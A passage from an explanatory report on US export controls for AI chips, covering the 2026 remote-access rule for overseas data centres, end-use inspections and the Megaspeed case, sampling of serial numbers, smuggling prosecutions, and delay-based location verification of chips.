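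**Changes after delivery.** A data centre may buy chips for European customers and sign up a Chinese one two years later. BIS treats this as a transfer within the country, even if the chips have not moved, and whoever possesses them needs authorisation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), this applies even to a company that had no part in the original shipment. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about the requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the supplier must also make clear in the notice that the company changing the use is responsible for applying.

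The main exclusion is for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as a shopping site or video app does. The supplier must still report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. A system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify. But the same chips can run a recommender system and train a chatbot at different times, and a data centre that does not look at its customers' work would have trouble noticing. Katten also found that the rule's text contradicts its preamble, since the text exempts recommender systems but the preamble gives their operators 90 days before they need a licence.

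A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that applying by then is not enough. An operator that gets no answer in time would have to stop the service or risk losing access to new chips. BIS did not define "significant volume", but WilmerHale think it probably meant the 12 million TPP threshold.

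The new rule adds to the October 2023 rule, which BIS now reads more broadly. In BIS's view, the older rule has always required a licence where a restricted-country company buys the chips for a data centre of any size or remotely uses more than half of its computing power. For example, it would require a licence where a data centre with 200 H100s rents 120 of them to a Chinese company, even though those 120 chips provide only 1.9 million TPP. BIS has invited companies that broke the older rule to report themselves, including those that relied on its earlier advice about cloud computing.

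None of this covers data centres in the United States, because a chip installed in Texas has not been exported. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia may still be able to rent as many in Texas without triggering the remote-access rule. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have required the Texan provider to check who the customer was.

### One operator and three related customers

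An imaginary Japanese operator has 3,000 H100s at two sites, in Osaka and Tokyo. Three of its customers have some connection with the same Shanghai technology group.

| Customer | H100s | TPP | Connection with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean cloud firm (Osaka) | 400 | 6.3 million | Subsidiary |
| Japanese games studio (Tokyo) | 300 | 4.7 million | Subsidiary |
| Japanese AI company (Osaka) | 200 | 3.2 million | Independent, but training a model for the group |

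If the operator looks at each customer separately, none comes near 12 million TPP. The two subsidiaries together total 11.1 million, still about 58 H100s short. Adding the AI company brings the total to 14.2 million, so the arrangement needs a licence.

The total depends on whether the two sites are linked. If they share an owner but cannot pool their work, the operator counts them separately, at 9.5 million TPP in Osaka and 4.7 million in Tokyo, and neither site reaches the threshold. A new network connection between them could therefore create a licence requirement even if the chips and customers stayed the same.

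It also depends on whether the operator has to add customers together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the rule is not clear on this for separate restricted customers. The threshold refers to computing power provided to "companies", and the plural suggests adding up all of them, even if they belong to rival groups. Katten recommend keeping a running total for each customer group across linked sites. That would catch the three customers here, but it would miss three unrelated Chinese companies renting 300 H100s each. Until BIS clarifies the rule, the safer course is to keep a total for each group and another for all restricted customers combined.

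Company registers should reveal who owns the cloud firm and the games studio. The AI company is harder to check because its owner and address are Japanese, and a contract may forbid it to name its client. If it refuses to say whom the model is for, the operator knows only that the customer's computing amounts to 11.1 million TPP. When the operator next orders chips, its supplier will ask about customers like this, and an incomplete answer could stop the shipment.

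### What landlords and resellers can know

The Japanese operator owns its machines, whereas a colocation landlord provides a building, electricity, cooling and security to tenants who bring their own servers. The landlord knows who its tenants are, how many racks they occupy and how much power they draw, but it usually cannot log in to the servers or see the tenants' customer accounts. If a tenant rents its machines to a reseller, and the reseller rents them to a developer training a model for someone else, there are three companies between the landlord and the final beneficiary.

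BIS may still hold the landlord partly responsible. WilmerHale read the licence requirement as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, though a landlord could argue that it does not possess its tenants' servers. A careful supplier will probably question both the landlord and the tenant anyway, because the presumption of knowledge applies to the supplier.

A reseller knows more about its customers than the data centre does, because it bills them. It can check a customer's identity and owners, and record how many chips the customer rents. The data centre sees only one large account, the reseller's, and has to trust the reseller's list of customers. The reseller may have reason to keep that list private, since a data centre that knew the customers could offer to serve them directly.

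Data centres can establish a customer's identity, ownership and amount of computing power if every company in the supply chain cooperates. The purpose of the work is much harder to establish. A cloud company may be able to tell from the pattern of use that a customer is training a large model, but it can't tell from this who commissioned the model, and usually has to ask.

Published lists of warning signs help only a little. BIS tells chip suppliers to be wary of a buyer that gives only a home address for a large order, has almost no presence online, or will not say where the chips are going. A serious evader will avoid the first two signs by renting an office and paying for a convincing website.

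Lawyers mostly recommend contracts. The law firm Katten suggests that operators require customers to state what they will use the computing power for, prohibit resale to restricted-country companies, and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. The statements and promises are declarations, which a dishonest customer will sign. An audit could verify them if the auditor saw records that the customer could not easily alter. But the operator earns money from the customer and has little reason to investigate closely once the paperwork is complete. The presumption about silence may push companies to produce plausible answers, whether or not anyone has checked them.

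### The government's case and the operators'

The government argues that a developer can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns. BIS says the rule stops companies from getting around the sales controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" and, according to The Vanguard USA, calls it "a logical extension of existing controls". If BIS is right to stop a Chinese developer from buying 10,000 H100s, it would be odd to let the same developer rent them across the border indefinitely. That is a good argument for some limit on renting, but it leaves open where the limit should be and who should do the checking.

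Operators' most practical complaint is that BIS has made them responsible for information they never collected. Many have signed confidentiality agreements that prevent them from passing on customers' names, and they may have to renegotiate them before February. They also have to measure customers' use against a threshold, although the method of counting is unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the rule to be "onerous for companies to apply in practice".

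The commercial cost is harder to judge, because Nvidia had already imposed its own restriction. In the summer of 2026 it told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue must come from customers outside China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Nvidia communicated the condition verbally and applied it to future deals. A Singapore-based cloud provider said it was struggling to find enough international customers outside America and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". The provider was complaining about Nvidia's condition rather than the BIS rule, but an operator that depends on Chinese customers will face a similar problem under both. A cloud company can also satisfy Nvidia and still need a licence from BIS, for example if it earns 40% of its revenue from Chinese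 customers but rents them several thousand chips.

There is also a case for tolerating some renting. A Chinese company that uses Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre leaves records with a foreign business that can cut off its access. If the company moves to Huawei chips at home, American officials lose the records and that control. The government can reply that its case-by-case reviews allow it to approve such arrangements with conditions. It won't be clear how often it does so until after the first decisions.

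### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct approach, which is to extend export controls to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to do this. He told Congress that China could use cloud services to get around the controls on physical chips. The House passed the bill in mid-January 2026 by an overwhelming majority, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). Timewell reported in August 2026 that the House had passed versions of the bill twice and that both had stalled in the Senate. As of 18 November 2026 it was not law, and it will have to be reintroduced if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

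The bill would leave the definition of "export" unchanged and create a separate category, remote access, which BIS could regulate directly. The November rule had to achieve a similar result indirectly, by treating a new cloud customer as a transfer of hardware. BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. BIS can point out that it still regulates controlled hardware, and that export law has long covered what people do with goods after delivery. Its claim looks strongest where a supplier is about to ship new chips to a data centre with large Chinese customers, and weaker where the chips have been in place for years and only the customer changes.

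The bill would give BIS firmer legal authority, but it would not make a reseller's records more accurate or identify tenants' customers to their landlord.

### Malaysia's missing customer data

A host government may know little about data centres' customers when such a rule takes effect, as happened in Malaysia. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported on 18 November 2026, the day before the US rule took effect, that the government expected data centres to obey it. Later that month Johari, the trade minister, admitted that his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China. The ministry had also not issued an official notice about the rule, because it was waiting for the US government to clarify it.

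Royce Tan of the Malaysian firm MBSB Research pointed out in an article from The Star, republished by The Straits Times, that Malaysia had never required operators to disclose their customers and that most operators had promised their clients confidentiality. He said colocation landlords in particular might have little idea who was using the machines. He recommended that the government first set up a confidential way for operators to report, so that it could identify the affected sites without exposing the operators' business.

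Johari's planned disclosure law would fill part of the gap. Besides the figures on GPUs and electricity, companies that want to build a data centre would have to name its operator and location, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*. Johari has said the ministry will collect customer information "on an ongoing basis" under the new requirements. He has not said whether "customer" means the direct customer, its ultimate parent or the company for which it trains models. If the law covers only direct customers, the ministry could record a Singaporean reseller instead of the Chinese group behind it.

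Current law also limits what the ministry can do with information about customers. Speedmatrix, a local subsidiary of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, has been accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Asked about the allegations, Johari said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the GPUs for use in its own data centres. Malaysia's permits cover the movement of chips, and a company can rent chips to someone in China without moving them across the border. Even complete customer data would therefore not by itself give Malaysia legal grounds to stop the service.

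### What EU law requires

The European Union has no equivalent of the remote-access rule, but two of its laws produce information about computing power. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must record the computing resources and time they used for training, and give these records to the EU's AI Office on request. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a training run passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

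The European threshold depends on the total number of operations performed, while the American one does not. Someone who rented 750 H100s, just under BIS's limit, and ran them for a year at 40% of their top speed would complete about 9 × 10^24 operations. If the run were slightly longer, a developer who wanted to sell the model in Europe would have to report it to the EU, but still wouldn't need a US licence.

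The EU's energy efficiency rules separately require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report annually on energy and water use and on computing and storage capacity, among other things. The EU collects these figures to measure efficiency and does not ask operators to name their customers or list their AI chips. Officials with both sets of records could learn how much computation went into a French model and how much electricity a data centre in Marseille used, but not whether the developer had trained the model there.

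## How do officials check that chips are where they should be?

Someone has to visit the building, or collect other evidence that the operator does not control, to confirm that chips are still at the location given in a monthly report. The main American method is the end-use check, in which officials visit to see whether an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and is being used as the exporter said. BIS made such visits long before AI chips became important, and it still has to check aircraft parts, machine tools and laboratory equipment too.

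### What happens during an end-use check

BIS selects sites by having its analysts search licence applications, shipping records and tips to find buyers that look out of place, such as a new trading company with a very large order. Officials make some checks before BIS grants a licence, to find out whether the buyer is a real business that could use the goods, and others after delivery, to see the goods themselves. An export control officer, a BIS official posted to an American embassy or consulate, usually makes the visit. Where BIS has nobody nearby, it can send agents from the United States or ask other embassy staff to go.

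American officials can search a building in another country only if the host government permits the visit and the company lets them in. In China the commerce ministry arranges the visits, so the company has time to prepare. Singapore is more cooperative but also sets limits. Its second trade minister told Parliament in February 2025 that customs officers help foreign investigators "to the extent our law permits", according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*.

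Once inside, the officer compares the goods with the licence and the shipping papers. For AI servers, that means counting machines, reading serial numbers and asking who uses them. Checking the electricity supply and the cooling also helps. A server running customers' work is much better evidence than a sealed crate, because a company that plans to ship its servers elsewhere has little reason to install them first.

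If BIS can't confirm that a buyer is genuine, it can put the company on its Unverified List. Sellers then can't use licence exceptions for that company and must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence. In October 2022 BIS also set a timetable for cases where a host government prevents a check. After 60 days, BIS begins moving the company to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it begins moving the company to the Entity List.

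A company can also obstruct a check by itself. In September 2025, BIS added an Indian firm, AR Sales, to the Entity List, partly because its "dilatory, evasive, or misleading behavior" had prevented checks or made them inaccurate (Federal Register, 2025). BIS had used the same words about another company a year earlier (Federal Register, *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2024). It accused both companies of diverting or trying to divert goods to Russia, so neither case shows that BIS would list a company for obstruction alone.

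The End-User Review Committee decides whether to list a company. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to the Federal Register, the committee adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

### How many checks BIS can make

In recent years BIS has had about a dozen export control officers abroad and has made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year on goods of every kind. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 financial year, up from $191 million, and that money also pays for writing rules and processing licences. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that one officer covered a region from Southeast Asia to Australia. That region includes four of the five countries that BIS identified in November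 2026 as unusually risky.

The monthly reports that sellers send to BIS cover only some exports of AI chips, so any comparison with these figures is rough. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China alone. If BIS devoted 1,500 checks a year to AI chips and examined 300 chips at each, it would see 450,000, fewer than half of that million. But the task is easier than this comparison suggests, because one visit can cover a site with tens of thousands of chips and an inspector can learn a lot from a sample. The number of buyers and buildings, and how quickly an officer can reach them, matter more than the number of chips.

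Nvidia also does some of the checking. It requires buyers of high-end servers to certify where and how they will use the machines and to accept in-person inspections, according to a New York Times investigation republished by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on the trade compliance team. The company has a conflict of interest, since the buyer it inspects may be about to place another order.

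### The Megaspeed case

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed was the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming firm, until the two separated in 2023. Nvidia decided that Megaspeed was no longer Chinese and could buy advanced chips. The purchases would have been illegal if 7Road had still owned Megaspeed, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). A human resources manager told the newspaper that most of the company's directors were based in China and most of its clients were Chinese.

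The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after it detected signs of possible diversion through its own monitoring. That September, a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. The boxed equipment worried officials because some companies show inspectors their hardware and later ship it elsewhere, though a data centre may also leave servers in boxes while it waits for electricity or cooling. The officials suspected that some chips had gone on to China but had no conclusive evidence.

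Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported more than 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. Their value is about twenty times BIS's annual budget. Bloomberg's figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by a commercial data company, so they are an outside estimate rather than a government finding. They could be too high if, for example, the company double-counted machines that entered Malaysia and then moved to Indonesia.

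In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The US government's public account of the visit, published in November 2026, does not include a chip count. The presence of Singaporean officers suggests that the agents went to the Singapore office, where there may have been few chips to count because Megaspeed's hardware was mostly in Malaysia and Indonesia.

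Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia imposed the ban after its employees visited a Megaspeed data centre, where some of the staff had not wanted them to examine the computer systems. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* also reports that he gave conflicting answers about whether Megaspeed had diverted chips. He said he did not believe it had sent chips to China, but acknowledged that it may have been smuggling them in 2025.

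The ban did not stop deliveries. More than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed over roughly the next eight months, according to shipping records cited in The Business Times. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that shipments of advanced chips had stopped by late July. Both accounts could be right if deliveries paused and then resumed, and Bloomberg found that a new batch arrived in November. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, which may explain how machines kept arriving after it cut off Megaspeed, but nobody has publicly shown this.

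In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce Department investigators to ask about the Megaspeed case, and they declined to meet him. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to suspend its work and hand over the case. The sequence of events does not establish that the email caused the transfer, as NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* acknowledges, although its headline implies that it did. The transfer changed the kind of case it was, because Commerce could have restricted Megaspeed's purchases on the basis of risk, whereas a criminal prosecutor has to prove a crime.

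Nvidia employees visited Megaspeed's sites several times. In its data centres they saw only a few thousand chips from the Blackwell generation, Nvidia's most advanced at the time, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's report. More than half of the hardware Megaspeed had imported was Blackwell. If that means more than half of the processors, it had imported at least 68,000 Blackwell processors, so most were not in the data centres that Nvidia described to US officials.

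Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. It would not say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing from the data centres. In November 2025 it said that the processors were "where they are supposed to be". In December it said that it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. Megaspeed had an innocent reason to have full warehouses. It had bought most of its processors in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when companies still expected the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirements to start on that date. Nvidia has not published a complete list of serial numbers with a location for each chip, which would have settled the question.

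In November 2026 Bloomberg found that a Shanghai company with business ties to Megaspeed had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell processors as security for a loan. The documents gave the rack's serial number, which reporters entered in a public warranty database to trace the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Gigabyte's private files identified the first buyer, but the company would not say who it was. According to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had sent the rack to China.

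On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, which means it will deny licences by default. According to Business Standard, the Commerce Department cited the risk of diversion, so the listing is not a finding that diversion took place. The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to buy new chips, spare parts and updates, but it does not recover any chips that have already gone.

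The listing came about two years after the inspector saw the boxes. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts said the State, Treasury and War departments had supported the listing, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that "commerce has the pen". A majority of the committee can formally outvote the Commerce Department, but Bessent's remark suggests that the department can still delay a listing that other members want. The delay had little to do with how many inspectors BIS employs.

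As of early December 2026, the US government had not charged Megaspeed with a crime, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that no authority had established an export-control violation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no violations. It also says it has hired a US law firm to inventory its processors. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed did not disclose how many processors it owned when it announced the inventory.

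The host governments have not found proof either. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country, though his trade ministry was still investigating. Singaporean police found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had made false statements when buying servers. But they concluded that she had deliberately given false information to play down her role in the company, and gave her a stern warning, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*. They are still investigating the company.

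### What 300 serial numbers can show

An inspector would not have to count 136,000 processors to test a claim that they were all present. Suppose the operator has declared a list of serial numbers and 1% of the chips on it are missing. Each number that the inspector picks at random has a 99% chance of belonging to a chip that is there. The chance that 300 such chips are all there is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. The general formula is:

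Chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of chips that are missing and n is the number the inspector checks. The size of the site makes little difference to the chance of finding a missing chip. If 40 chips are missing from a site with 4,000, a sample of 300 has nearly a 96% chance of including one of them. At a site with 136,000 chips and the same share missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance.

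| Share of chips missing | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

A small percentage of the chips can be a lot of computing power. If Megaspeed's 136,000 processors were all H100s, 1% would be 1,360 chips with a combined TPP of about 21.5 million, nearly twice the threshold in the remote-access rule. The inspector would have to check about 540 serial numbers to have a 95% chance of noticing a gap of 758 H100s, which is just enough to exceed the threshold.

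The calculation only works if the list is complete. An operator that received 10,000 chips and declared 9,000 could pass every check, because the inspector would never pick one of the 1,000 undeclared chips. The inspector therefore needs a list from another source, such as the server maker's delivery records. BIS's new monthly reports could help show that the declared total was too low, but without serial numbers the inspector cannot draw a sample from them.

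The choice of chips also has to be random. If the operator decides which hall to open, or says that one building is closed for repairs, the inspector learns only about the chips the operator chose to show. Inspectors should visit several sites at the same time, or the operator could move machines between them. This is difficult for BIS, which needs consent for each visit and may have only one officer in the region.

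To get the 95% chance in the table, the inspector has to pick the 300 chips separately, which may mean walking to nearly 300 different servers. Reading all eight chips in each of 38 servers would be more convenient and would give 304 serial numbers, but it is less likely to reveal a loss because chips usually go missing a whole server at a time. If 1% of the servers are gone, checking 38 of them has only about a 32% chance of finding a gap. If the chips are in racks of 72 and 1% of the racks are gone, checking five racks covers 360 chips but has only about a 5% chance.

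Finally, the serial numbers must be impossible to fake, which ordinary ones are not. In December 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, and Nvidia asked the large server makers Dell and Super Micro to make spot checks in Southeast Asia. Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had passed Super Micro's recent inspections, and some customers had reportedly copied serial numbers onto other machines, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*. An inspector who trusts a copied number will record a missing chip as present, however large the sample is. A chip that can prove its identity with a secret key would be much harder to imitate, and the same technology could help verify its location.

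If all 300 chips in the sample are present, the inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all the chips are missing, but not that none are. One missing chip does not prove diversion, because it may be away for repair, but it gives the inspector a reason to ask for the repair record and check many more chips.

### Trackers and prosecutions

Officials can track a shipment without anyone's cooperation. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US officials had secretly placed location trackers in some server shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. The servers came from Dell and Super Micro and contained Nvidia and AMD chips. According to Windows Central's *We don't install secret tracking devices in our products*, officials typically hid the trackers in the packaging. Dell said it was not aware of such a programme, and Nvidia said it did not install secret trackers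 in its products.

A tracker's signal is good evidence because the buyer does not control it, at least until somebody finds the device. But a tracker in the packaging only shows where the box went, and someone may remove the server from the box at the first warehouse. Officials also have to suspect a shipment before it leaves so that they can plant a tracker in it. Trackers therefore help officials build a case against a particular group, but do little to confirm where most exported chips are.

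The Justice and Commerce departments said in November 2026 that US prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. In the largest case, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro in March 2026, alleging that they had used a company in Southeast Asia to send servers on to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors put the value of the servers diverted during a few weeks in the spring of 2025 at about $510 million. They also alleged that the group had shown auditors dummy servers, which would fool any inspector who only counted machines. A broker has since pleaded guilty, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

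In a separate case announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, in August 2026. Prosecutors accused them of smuggling 74 servers with Blackwell chips, worth nearly $40 million, to China. The year before, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told reporters that a Blackwell system weighed nearly two tonnes and would not fit in a pocket or a backpack. The Taiwanese indictment includes a text message in which one defendant asked for a forklift. The weight of a rack makes theft by one person unlikely, but a freight company can still move one.

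After three arrests in February 2025, Singapore's case had grown to involve five people and six companies by November 2026. Prosecutors had brought 41 charges against an executive over the purchase of 917 servers in 41 transactions, alleging that his two companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to a supplier's criminal activity. If each server held eight chips, the servers would contain about 7,300 chips, or roughly 116 million TPP if all were H100s.

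An Nvidia spokesperson played down the problem, saying that the diversion found in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent". But court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators caught, so the figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all diversion. It would also be a bad detection target for inspectors, because if half of one percent of chips were diverted, a random sample of 300 would include none of the diverted chips more than a fifth of the time.

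### Paying people to report smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay insiders to report to BIS, such as a warehouse worker who knows that the servers there are dummies or a sales manager who knows that the customer on an invoice isn't the real one. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it in May 2026. It still needs approval from the House and the president's signature.

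Under the bill as introduced, BIS would set up a secure way to report violations of the chip controls. Employers could not punish staff for reporting. Someone whose information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of it. On a fine of $50 million, that would be $5 million to $15 million, probably more than most people could earn by keeping quiet. The fines would pay for the programme.

Rewarding informants would suit BIS because a tip can direct its few officers to the right building. It would also attract mistaken tips and tips from competitors who want to cause trouble, so BIS would need more analysts to sort through them. The reward depends on somebody paying the fine, and a shell company with an empty bank account won't. The bill would therefore do most to encourage reports from inside server makers, distributors and cloud companies that have American business to lose.

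## Can a chip prove where it is?

An H100 contains a secret number, called a key, which is much harder to copy than the serial numbers smugglers have used to fool inspectors. Researchers have proposed checking a chip's location from hundreds of kilometres away, using the key to identify the chip and the speed of light to calculate the farthest it could be.

Location verification is any method of getting evidence of where a chip is, whether from the chip, its software or a site audit. Delay-based location verification, or "pinging", uses the timing of the chip's replies. Pinging could help BIS decide which buildings its few officers abroad should visit.

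### How a reply time limits the distance

Pinging needs servers at known places, called landmarks. Each chip has a private key from the factory. The landmark has a matching public key, which can check the chip's signature but cannot produce one. A single check has five steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a long random number, known as a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
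3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives.
4. It uses the public key to check that the right chip signed the right number.
5. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be random. If the operator could predict it, the chip could sign it in advance and a computer close to the landmark could send the stored reply.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, described how this could work for AI chips in 2024. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* starts from the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so:

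Greatest distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is therefore within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The reply time includes the time the chip spends signing, so each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the limit.

Suppose a company says its H100s are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, but BIS suspects they are in Shenzhen. Three landmarks ping one of the chips.

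| Landmark | Reply time | Chip must be within | Fastest possible reply from Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2 ms | 200 km | 26 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 5 ms | 500 km | 25 ms |
| Bangkok | 20 ms | 2,000 km | 17 ms |

The Singapore reply clears the company, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore and a chip there could not reply within 2 milliseconds. The Bangkok reply alone would not have cleared it, because a chip in Shenzhen could also have replied within 20 milliseconds. Landmarks therefore need to be close to where the chips are supposed to be.

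Even the Singapore reply doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, because a circle of 200 km around Singapore also includes Singapore itself and several Indonesian islands. The reply is enough to establish that the chip is not in China, but not to enforce a licence for Malaysia alone.

The operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but it cannot make the chip look closer than it is, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. If a chip in Shenzhen waited before answering, the Singapore landmark would calculate an even larger circle, which would not help the company show that the chip was in Johor. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that long delays could expand the possible area to the whole globe, which would itself be a reason to investigate.

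Radio and satellite signals can travel faster than light does in fibre, at up to 300 km a millisecond. A cautious official could base the calculation on that speed, which no operator could exceed. A reply from Shenzhen to Singapore would then take at least 17 milliseconds, still far more than 2. But a chip that replied in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away, rather than 1,000 km, so honest operators would find it harder to show where their chips were.

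### What a slow reply means

If the chip supposedly in Johor took 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, it might be in Shenzhen, or it might have a bad internet connection. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart.

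Using some real reply times, IAPS estimated that a check based on the speed of light in a vacuum might fail to confirm a nearby chip's location more than half the time. *AI Compute Governance*, which works through a few exercises with the method, also identifies frequent false alarms as a potential problem. A fast reply is close to proof that a chip is nearby, but the risk of false alarms means that a slow reply is only a reason to ask questions.

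A design outline also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends sending about 20 pings and using the fastest reply. Congestion can only add time, so that reply is the closest to the physical minimum. The landmarks would also ping each other to measure how long messages usually take over known distances in that region. Officials would compare results over hours or days and act only on a consistent pattern.

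This calibration makes the estimates more precise but less certain. If messages in a region usually travel at half the speed of light in fibre, the system may assume that a 10-millisecond reply comes from within 500 km. A chip with an unusually direct connection could send the same reply from 1,000 km away. Before accusing someone of smuggling, officials should check whether their result relies only on the speed of light in fibre or also on an assumption about the local network.

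Published error ranges vary with the number and placement of landmarks. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods, and cites recent research with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were very well placed. The design outline reports accuracy within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States with 450. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An error of 100 km would hardly matter in Johor but could matter a great deal near a border. IAPS notes that the Polish city of Gdansk is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad.

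A landmark's recorded location can also be wrong. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests whether a rented chip could be where its provider claims by looking for a location that fits the reply times from many landmarks at once. Of the 169 landmarks that responded, one had a reply time that was physically impossible for its registered position, because the operator had recorded its location incorrectly. The researchers could discard that result after comparing it with the other 168, but with only two landmarks in a country, it would be hard to tell which one was wrong.

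### Why not use GPS?

Satellite positioning is far more precise, but it works badly in data centres. It is accurate to within about 3 to 100 metres in most conditions, according to IAPS. The signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and concrete, metal racks and electrical interference can block them. An owner could put an antenna on the roof and run a cable to the servers, but an official would then have to trust the antenna and the cable.

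GPS is also easy to fake. The receiver calculates its position from public signals that anyone with a transmitter can imitate, and researchers have done so with equipment costing about $200. Even an untampered chip in Shenzhen would report that it was in Johor if someone broadcast the right false signals to it. In delay-based verification, the landmark measures the delay, so the result doesn't rely on the chip's report of its own position.

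Some newer satellite signals carry a digital signature that makes them harder to imitate. One proposal in the design outline is to use signed signals from Europe's Galileo system for data centres close to a restricted country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers pinging chips over satellite links. Both ideas require the owner to install an antenna, and the second also requires someone to pay for the satellite service.

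### What companies and researchers have tried on real chips

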